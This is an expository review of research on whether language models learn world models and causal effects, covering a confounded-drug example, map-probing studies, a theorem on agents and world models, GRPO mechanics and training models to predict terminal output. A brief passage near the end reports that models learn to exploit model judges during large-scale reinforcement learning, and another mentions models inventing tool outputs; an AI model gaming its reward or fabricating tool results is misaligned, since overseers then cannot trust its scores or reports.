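| Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Language models have no goal (Sutton) | The objective |
| They learn what people say, not what happens (Sutton) | The data |
| Surprises during use do not change them (Sutton) | The data, because nothing from use reaches the weights |
| Human text is a good starting point for learning from experience (Patel) | The data |
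| Good prediction requires understanding (Sutskever) | The learned representation |
| Agents cannot predict the outcomes of their actions (LeCun) | The learned representation |
| World models need more than text (LeCun) | The data |

Sutton is right about the objective of pretraining, though later reinforcement learning supplies a goal. The claims about data and representations are harder to settle.

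### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of severe and mild cases of an illness. Doctors give a drug mostly to the severe ones:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get the drug | 90% | 10% |
| Recover with the drug | 50% | 95% |
| Recover without it | 30% | 85% |

The drug helps both groups. But if the hospital's records leave out severity, they show this:

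P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.545

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.1 · 0.3 + 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.795

Patients who took the drug recovered less often because most of them were severely ill. If someone instead gave the drug to everyone, or to no one, the recovery rates would be

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.95 = 0.725

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.85 = 0.575

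A model that predicts these records perfectly will forecast a 54.5% chance of recovery after a prescription, which is correct for the doctors' patients. If the model then chose treatments by comparing its forecasts, it would never give the drug, and 57.5% of its patients would recover instead of the 72.5% who could have.

More records of the same kind would not correct this. The records would look the same if all patients were equally ill and the drug really lowered the recovery rate from 79.5% to 54.5%. Half of the patients took the drug, and the records don't show how they would have done without it or how the other half would have done with it. Without further assumptions, the drug's average effect could be anything from a loss of 62.5 percentage points to a gain of 37.5.

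If the records include severity, a model can compare cases of equal severity. It will find gains of 20 points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones, which average to the true 15. If the records leave severity out, Sutskever's argument applies to the extent that they contain clues about it. For example, if a doctor's notes mention a high fever, a model that infers severity from them will predict recovery better and so have a lower log loss. Without such clues, even the best possible predictor doesn't need to represent severity.

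### When the record contains experiments

Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causation, concluded more generally that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can learn associations but cannot reason about actions, whatever its objective (quoted in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*). Lampinen and colleagues reply that a model can passively receive data that somebody collected by experiment. The results in a scientific paper, for example, are still experimental results when someone else reads them.

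In the hospital example, suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Severe cases are then equally common in both groups, and the records show recovery rates of 72.5% and 57.5%. A next-token predictor trained on these records, or on an article that reports them, can learn the drug's true average effect without treating anyone.

Logs that interleave actions and results can also help, as in the driving example. In a recorded terminal session, the output shows what each command did, and it comes from the computer rather than a person. Zhu points out that the same training objective can teach inverse dynamics, or identifying the action that led from one observation to the next. A hidden cause can still mislead the model. For example, if a programmer checks in another window that a file is unused before deleting it, the log will make deleting files look safer than it is.

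Written explanations can supply what a log of actions leaves out. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. The researchers trained agents to copy an expert and also to predict explanations of the rewards. When a later test separated the three features, agents chose the object that was unusual in the feature their explanations had described, whether colour, shape or texture.

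### Learning to experiment by copying

A record cannot contain the effect of every action an agent may later consider, but the agent may learn from it a general method for discovering those effects. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern and strength of these influences changed between episodes.

In the first phase of an episode, the agent had five steps. At each one, it could set a variable to 4 or −4 and see how all the variables responded. In the second phase, it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and its reward depended on E's value after it acted. An expert experimented on each variable in turn and then chose the best action for the goal. A transformer learned from records of the expert by behaviour cloning alone.

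In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent had to discover this from its own experiments and act on it, although it had never seen an expert use such a link. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the best ones much more often than they matched those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E, or relying on correlations.

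The method needed varied examples. The main experiment allowed 1,277 patterns of influence in training. With 428, the agent did less well on new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly. It also did much worse when it could only watch the variables change instead of experimenting on them. When there were ten variables and a cue marked five as relevant, the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

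This success is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' warning about learning from experts with hidden knowledge, because the record included the expert's experiments, so the learner could see the evidence that justified his final choice, whereas the records of the prize-or-frog game contain only the choice. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents trained on their own actions to develop more reliable strategies, and they note that the worlds in their study had few variables and few possible experiments.

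They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. It read four examples of a game in which a player finds out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. Only two of these features ever earned the reward in the examples. The model could usually play correctly when the third feature mattered if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not if they included neither. However, when texture was the third feature, performance dropped sharply if the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as he had found the answer.

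### A street map learned from directions

These tests measure behaviour. Other researchers have asked whether next-token training gives a model an internal representation of what each action does. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed only the start, the destination and the directions travelled, such as "north" or "southwest", so the model never saw which intersections the route passed through.

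The models' first choice of turn was legal almost every time, but Vafa and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that chose among the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without looking at the board. Vafa and colleagues also proved that a model that always identifies exactly which tokens may come next must have recovered the whole structure. This is a precise version of Sutskever's claim for a world with finitely many states and no randomness. However, a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering that structure.

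Their stricter test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so both should allow the same continuations. Out of a perfect score of 1, a model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. When they replaced about 10% of the turns, the shortest-route model completed a valid route 6% of the time and the random-walk model always did. When they replaced 75%, the random-walk model's success rate fell to 51%.

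Random walks, unlike shortest routes, contain many wrong turns and show what can follow them. This may explain the difference between the two models, though the random-walk model was also trained on about 30 times as many routes. In Othello, a model trained on artificially generated games coped almost perfectly when moves were forced on it, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Records of experts may therefore teach less about the consequences of actions than records of aimless behaviour.

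Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that model. For each intersection, they identified a direction in the model's hidden states. To test whether the model could predict the result of an action, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a legal move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. Probes that read the result of each move from hidden states during ordinary rides were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not been fitted to.

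The first of these results is stronger evidence because the model itself computed where the move led. After training only on next-token prediction, it combined a state and an action to get the next state, as a world model must. Changing the encoded position also changed the model's moves, so the model was using its map. A separate internal compass pointed towards the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the moves stayed legal but the model had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

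The model failed the earlier tests because its signal for the current position sometimes weakened. The directions representing thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal is weak, the model can predict moves as if it were at a different intersection. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from the destination, which were very rare in training. Strengthening the signal removed much of the probability that the model gave to illegal moves. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the model had represented the correct shared intersection for both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

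A low score on that test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a map. This makes it hard to interpret Vafa and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on a version of the test. The Manhattan results are also limited, because nothing missing from the routes affects where a move leads. Going north from a given corner leads to the same place regardless of who chose the move or why, whereas what happens after a drug is prescribed can depend on who prescribed it and why.

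### Predicting orbits without learning forces

A model can also predict a system well without learning what drives it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces. But its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

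The data made this outcome likely. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet moved in a regular ellipse, and a model could extend the ellipse without representing any force. Kepler predicted orbits this way before Newton explained them. But extending an ellipse doesn't show how the orbit would change after an intervention, such as doubling the mass of the sun.

The same method gave weak results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models on many small artificial tasks and checked whether they treated identical boards alike and distinguished different ones. The models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, which represented intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions, but that model also had an accurate map. Fine-tuning shows which distinctions a model readily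 applies to new tasks, but the model may contain others that it doesn't apply.

### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can already act well must have learned what its actions cause, because anyone who can give it enough different goals can work this out from its choices.

Suppose a robot's push opens a jammed door 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can reach in two ways. If it first turns left, the next 100 pushes must open the door at most k times. If it first turns right, they must open it more than k times. A capable robot will turn right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, so the experimenter can infer the probability without asking the robot for a prediction.

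The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random.
- For every goal made up of at most n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If p is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, then the estimate p̂ obtained from the agent's choices satisfies

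|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with goals of up to 101 subgoals and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Longer goals and a higher success rate both reduce it. The argument fails for an agent whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices contain no information about these probabilities.

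The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so it does not show that next-token prediction can produce a general agent. But it implies that, under its assumptions, a language model able to reach many long-term goals must have learned what its actions cause, whether or not it also predicts what people say. The proof needs only a small set of goals, but these are unusual, and an agent that succeeds at ordinary tasks may fail at them. Richens and colleagues also caution that although the agent's policy contains this information, the agent may not use it to plan.

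The method was tested on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals.

Real agents rarely see the whole state, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate for a given goal length.

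Even an agent that satisfies the theorem may not know every cause. For example, it has to know how a drug will change a patient's temperature and pulse, but it doesn't have to know whether the temperature affects the pulse or the reverse. Richens and colleagues point out that it would need to know this to adapt to a changed environment, such as one in which something else was keeping the patient's temperature down.

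## Reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs

Records show how other people's actions turned out, but not how the model's own attempts would have. Reinforcement learning provides this information by having the model make attempts and scoring them. A common method for language models is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first. This training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero and raised accuracy on a school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

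### One GRPO update

The model first writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward. For R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, or whether the code passed its tests, and on whether the reasoning was in the required format. The trainer then computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

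Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75), or 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 each |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on how the trainer defines the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

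The first step of the update moves the parameters in the direction

(1/4) · Σ over i of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

This is REINFORCE with the advantage in place of the reward. It raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers the probability of those in the other three. With plain REINFORCE, the three wrong answers would have contributed nothing to the update, because their reward is zero.

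A trainer may take several steps on the same answers, so GRPO limits how far each batch can move the model. Once the probability of a good answer has risen, or that of a bad answer has fallen, by more than a set proportion, that answer stops contributing to the updates. Many versions also penalize the model for departing from a reference model.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, the update lowers the probability of all ten. Good steps become more likely overall only if they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

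If all four answers are wrong, every reward is zero, and so is their mean. The standard deviation is also zero, so trainers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the question from this group. The same happens when all four answers are correct.

A model that answers correctly with probability p gets all G answers in a group wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. R1-Zero's training used groups of 16. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly gets all 16 answers wrong 19% of the time. With a 1% chance, this happens 85% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, 98% of the time.

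Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. A single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when eight of the 16 are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions whose answers are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. It reports a proposal to drop the division, but warns that this would give less weight to rare successes on hard questions.

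### Questions that do not answer back

GRPO trains the model on its own text, including its mistakes, and rewards or penalizes early tokens based on how the whole answer turns out. On a star graph, for example, the reward would depend almost entirely on which node the model chooses first.

A single-turn maths problem still has no environment that responds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which changes the state only by adding that token to the text. They compare the problem to a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. The checker's verdict arrives after the last token, so the model never has to react to it.

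*DeepDiver* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model that searches the web, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses it for mathematics with tools. A search query determines which pages come back, and those pages determine which query makes sense next, so several attempts at the same question can soon lead to different situations. If the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every query in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish a good query from one that happened to return a useful page. GRPO also has no term that rewards the model for predicting what a search will return.

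DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, had little training of this kind. Guo and colleagues report that it could not use search engines or calculators, and that slow evaluations had limited reinforcement learning on software engineering.

### When worked solutions are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning can succeed quickly where next-token prediction has failed. The task is parity, which amounts to deciding whether a series of coin tosses contains an odd or even number of heads. Some training examples give only the final answer, while others are long and give the running answer after each toss.

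The short examples are very hard to learn from because knowing only some of the tosses gives no clue to the answer. Someone who knows 49 of 50 tosses still has to guess. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn this in one step. In a long example, each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next toss.

When 25% of the examples were long, a transformer trained on more than ten million sequences of 50 tosses still scored about 50% if it always wrote its most probable token. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote a long, correct solution 25% of the time, which shows that it had learned the long method. Otherwise it wrote a short guess, so its accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 62.5%.

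Let p be the share of long examples. The first toss gives the first entry of every long answer, and by chance it also matches half of the short ones, so it is the most probable start. After writing it, the model has these probabilities:

- stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p)
- continue: 2p/(1 + p)

When p is 25%, the probability of stopping after the first toss is 60% and the probability of continuing is 40%, so a model that takes the most probable token stops. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping when p exceeds 1/3, and the transformers began to succeed at about that value. The model copies the proportions in its training data, as in the example of the experts who usually chose the worse action.

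Rewarding correct answers changes the proportions. Long solutions are always correct and short guesses are correct half the time, so training on the model's correct answers doubles the odds of a long solution:

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ/(1 + pₙ)

If the share starts at 25%, one round raises it to 40%, which is past the threshold. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and then 39%, so six rounds are enough.

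Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model, a series of linear predictors, with a reward that checks the whole written solution. After next-token training, the model uses the two methods in the same proportions as the training data, and taking the most probable token fails if p is below 1/3. Reinforcement learning then takes on the order of log((1 − p)/p) rounds. The total number of training steps grows only polynomially with the number of tosses, unless long examples are exponentially rare.

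In the experiments, transformers reached 100% accuracy soon after reinforcement learning began, and their answers grew from 1 token to 50. Reinforcement learning usually worked even when the reward checked only the final answer. If it started before the model had learned the long method well, the model's answers could get longer without becoming correct. With only 11 or 12 tosses, transformers eventually learned the task from next-token training alone. The network could therefore represent the answer, and the obstacle was the number of examples it needed.

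Multiplication gave similar results. When 25% of examples showed the working, a small transformer's accuracy on five-digit numbers rose from about 0% to about 100% during reinforcement learning. For seven-digit numbers with working in 10% of examples, the model did not learn the long method from next-token training in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no long-method answers to reinforce.

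Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on examples of school maths problems, only 5% of which included reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example, and then higher. By the end, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the later gains drew on what the model had learned in pretraining.

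### Routes that no record contains

The parity data always included some complete solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that has to find routes missing from its training records. The model learns a fixed map of 100 nodes with one-way connections. The star-graph prompts listed the connections, but here the prompt gives only a start and a target, so the model has to remember the connections. The training records are random walks for about 20% of the possible start-target pairs, and the tests use the other pairs.

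Wang and colleagues assume that the model chooses the next node from the target and the current node alone, which the attention patterns of their small transformer support. The lowest log loss then comes from copying frequencies:

probability of next node k = N(target, current, k) / Σ over k′ of N(target, current, k′)

N is the number of times the three nodes occur together in the records. If 8 of 10 recorded visits to node 7 on the way to node 20 continue to node 12, the model chooses node 12 with probability 80%. If no recorded route to node 31 passes through node 7, the loss does not determine which node the model chooses from node 7 on the way to node 31, even if other recorded routes lead from 7 to 12 and from 12 to 31.

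With a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, policy-gradient training has the same loss as supervised training on the model's own correct routes. Its advantage comes from the data the model generates by trying routes missing from the records, since it learns from those that work. In the experiments, more supervised training on the old records lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy-gradient training raised it.

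But policy-gradient training also makes the model's routes less varied. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and the model samples one more often by chance. The update makes that node more probable, so the model samples it even more often, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. Wang and colleagues proved that, once the model has ruled out invalid moves, its expected distance from an even choice among the valid nodes never shrinks. In their experiments, the model kept only one route per pair, and accuracy on new pairs fell as variety disappeared. GRPO would stop updating once every answer in a group was correct, but it could lose routes before then.

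A penalty for departing from the original model preserves variety at a cost. Let b(k) be the original probability of node k, s(k) the chance that k leads to a valid route, and λ the strength of the penalty. Training settles at probabilities proportional to

b(k) · exp(s(k)/λ)

for the nodes that it has not ruled out altogether. If the only good node started at 10%, it reaches 94% with λ = 0.2 but only 23% with λ = 1. The penalty therefore helps most when the original model is already good.

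Q-learning can avoid this trade-off. It estimates the value of each next node as the immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for any step between unconnected nodes. They proved that, if the model keeps trying every option, each node that is connected to the current one and can lead to the target gets a value of 1. Because these nodes have equal values, training does not push the model to drop any of them. Q-learning can also learn from routes that a different policy produced.

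Q-learning needs a reward for each step. When it received a reward only for a complete valid route, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the update carried later values back across impossible steps as readily as across real ones. With step rewards, Q-learning matched the policy gradient on the training pairs and did better on new ones. Q-learning had an advantage in this comparison, because the policy gradient received feedback only on whether the whole route was valid.

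### Do the gains include new abilities?

In the parity study, reinforcement learning increased how often the model used a method it already knew. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning does little else for reasoning models. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

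These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

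Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of one mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers also read the base models' correct answers to 25 hard school maths problems and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every k they tested.

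They suggest that the pretrained model limits exploration, because there are far too many possible answers to search at random. The loss of variety that Wang and colleagues found may help explain why pass@256 fell. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly, it still did worse than the base model at large k.

Their experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and didn't settle whether much more training would change the result. A high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training introduces problems in a planned order.

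Some gains do not require an informative reward. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 100 maths prompts with random rewards and its maths scores improved, confirming an earlier finding. The same training reduced an OLMo 3 model's score on school maths from 86% to about 32%. They explain that repeated training on a few prompts makes a model more certain of whatever it already tended to write, which helps only if that was usually correct.

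Their main experiments varied how likely a model was to succeed before training. In one task, the model received a sparse reward, given only if it produced a particular film quotation entirely correctly. The success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9% for one model and from 0.5% to 10% for another. A third model, which never produced the quotation, learned nothing. A dense reward, which gave partial credit for similar text, raised the second model's success rate to nearly 50%.

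They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem. The sparse reward was for the correct answer, while the dense reward also gave credit for five intermediate results:

| Starting model | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Already trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

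Partial credit helps because failed attempts can then receive different scores. In GRPO, four failures with partial scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 have advantages of about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. If all four score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Clay and colleagues also found that the unmodified model combined partial steps into valid solutions different from the one they had used to train the second model. They conclude that sparse rewards cause the limit that Yue and colleagues observed, and that models can learn new behaviour from dense, accurate rewards.

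The evidence for the second claim is weaker. At 3.9% per attempt, the unmodified model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it already had the ability. The model that started at zero never reached the correct answer, although its partial score rose to about 0.6. The experiments do show that dense rewards can rescue stalled training. They also show that whether sparse rewards work depends on more than the starting success rate, since they worked from 3.5% in the quotation task but barely helped from 3.9% in the maths problem.

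The dense reward also relied on knowing the solution's key steps, and Clay and colleagues did not test whether the skill carried over to other problems. Accurate partial credit is harder to give when nobody knows the solution. A second model could judge the steps, but Guo and colleagues avoided such judges for reasoning tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

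All of these experiments used single-turn tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could give a model experiences that its pretraining did not contain. The environment determines what each command returns, so even a familiar command can produce a result the model has not seen before.

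## Training a model to predict what follows its own actions

When a model runs a command during GRPO training, the environment's reply enters its context and can affect its next command, but the model isn't rewarded for predicting that reply. Several research groups have tried to train models to predict these replies by applying ordinary log loss to them.

### Which tokens each loss covers

Suppose an agent has to fix a short program in a terminal. The session is one string of tokens, in which the agent's commands (actions) alternate with the terminal's replies (observations):

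| Text | Type | GRPO | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sum.py print the total. | Task | No | No |
| `cat sum.py` | Action | Yes | No |
| `total = 2 + 2; print(totl)` | Observation | No | Yes |
| `python sum.py` | Action | Yes | No |
| `NameError: name 'totl' is not defined` | Observation | No | Yes |
| `sed -i 's/totl/total/' sum.py; python sum.py` | Action | Yes | No |
| `4` | Observation | No | Yes |

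GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the action tokens depending on whether the final program works. The prediction loss scores the model's forecasts of the observation tokens. A model with the program in its context can predict the error if it detects the misspelling, and it can predict the 4 if it infers what its edit did.

Pretraining already applies this loss to recordings of people's terminal sessions, where a hidden cause can mislead the model, as in the earlier example of the deleted file. When the model chooses the command itself, it bases the choice only on its context, so nothing outside the context influences both the command and the reply. A correct prediction of the reply is therefore also correct for do(a). Training on these replies comes close to the learning from consequences that Sutton says language models lack, but it still stops when people start to use the model.

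Developers normally leave observation tokens out of the loss. *Selective Rollout* (2026) warns that including them destabilises training, because unexpected terminal output causes sudden large updates. This warning applies to the policy-gradient loss, which multiplies each token's log-probability by the attempt's advantage, so a failed attempt would also train the model to consider the true replies less likely. A separate log loss avoids this second problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, objects that a model that learns to predict tool outputs may invent them instead of calling the tool. The program that runs the agent can limit this risk by stopping the model after each command and inserting the real reply.

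### Trying other actions at an expert's states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations. At each state that the expert reached, the model proposes several other actions, and the environment carries them out and returns the results, without any reward. Zhang and colleagues use these results in two ways:

- Implicit world modelling trains the model to predict the state that follows each action, including the expert's, and then to copy the expert's actions.
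- Self-reflection gives the model the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and asks it to explain why the expert's was better. The model then learns to write this explanation followed by the expert's action.

In an online shop, for example, the expert might choose a blue shirt for $15 when the budget is $20. If the model proposes a red one for $30, its explanation can include the fact that the red shirt is over budget.

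The experiments covered eight environments and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. They are success rates except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer:

| Environment | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
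| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points, with the same number of training steps. In WebShop, they did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. When Zhang and colleagues later applied GRPO in three environments, the models that had trained on their own actions again scored higher than the models trained by imitation.

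There is some evidence that the observed results matter for self-reflection. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those explanations lowered success in WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%. For world modelling, a comparison with training on imitation alone can't show whether the predicted states had to be the true ones.

### ECHO

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add prediction to reinforcement learning itself. Their loss, the Environment Cross-entropy Hybrid Objective, is

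GRPO loss on action tokens + λ · average log loss on terminal output

with λ = 0.05. It needs no extra attempts, because GRPO already runs the network over the whole session. If all the attempts at a task fail, GRPO learns nothing from them, but the replies still provide targets for prediction.

TerminalBench-2.0 consists of 89 difficult terminal tasks. With five attempts at each, pass@1 was:

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ECHO |
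|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

Out of 445 attempts, ECHO raised the number of successes from 12 to 23 for the 8B model, from 23 to 48 for the 14B model, and only from 34 to 35 for the expert-trained model. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the 14B gain is well outside the sampling noise, but the 8B gain could be partly luck. ECHO helped all three models on 100 easier tasks like those in training, where it beat GRPO by 8.8 points for the 8B model, 9.6 for the 14B model and 4.7 for the expert-trained model.

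Models trained with ECHO also learned how terminals respond. Shrivastava and colleagues measured log loss on terminal replies to commands chosen by a different model, Qwen3-32B. On the easier tasks, ECHO reduced the 8B model's average loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07. GRPO raised the 8B model's success rate from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed its loss, so a model can get much better at a task without getting much better at predicting its environment.

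Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their strongest 8B model on prediction alone, without rewards, for 100 steps. At the best checkpoint, success rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those in training, by 10.0 on Python scripting and by 5.2 on a third set, but fell by 3.9 on a fourth. Choosing the best checkpoint exaggerates such gains. For the last three sets, they also kept only attempts in which every command was well formed, a filter that itself favours competent behaviour.

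### Commands with predictable results

The weight on prediction, λ, has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues found that values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well and that performance stalled or declined at 0.1. At 0.2, some models collapsed into useless behaviour that produced easily predictable terminal output.

The prediction update does not push a model to choose commands with predictable output. Suppose one command always prints the same line, while another prints one of four equally likely lines. A perfect forecaster loses 0 bits on the first and 2 bits on the second, so a model could lower its average loss by always running the first. But the trainer treats the session as fixed and only raises the probability of each observed line given the command. Once the forecasts are perfect, these updates average to zero for either command.

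For training to give the model an incentive to choose the dull command, the gradient would need another term, the prediction loss multiplied by ∇ log π(a | s). ECHO leaves out this term, which is the steering term in the two-part gradient of performative risk. Developers could still bring the incentive back by selecting among models for low prediction loss, as with self-fulfilling forecasts.

The collapse probably has a less direct cause. The same parameters produce the forecasts and the commands, so a large update to the forecasts can change the commands as a side effect. If the model drifts towards dull commands, its next training sessions contain mostly dull replies and few successes, and GRPO may then fail to correct the drift. Shrivastava and colleagues say that the two objectives compete at high weights, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

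A second difficulty is that much terminal output, such as a random file name, is unpredictable. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the log loss −log p with 1 − p, and drops tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The two losses push up the observed token's score in proportion to

- log loss: 1 − p
- replacement: p(1 − p)

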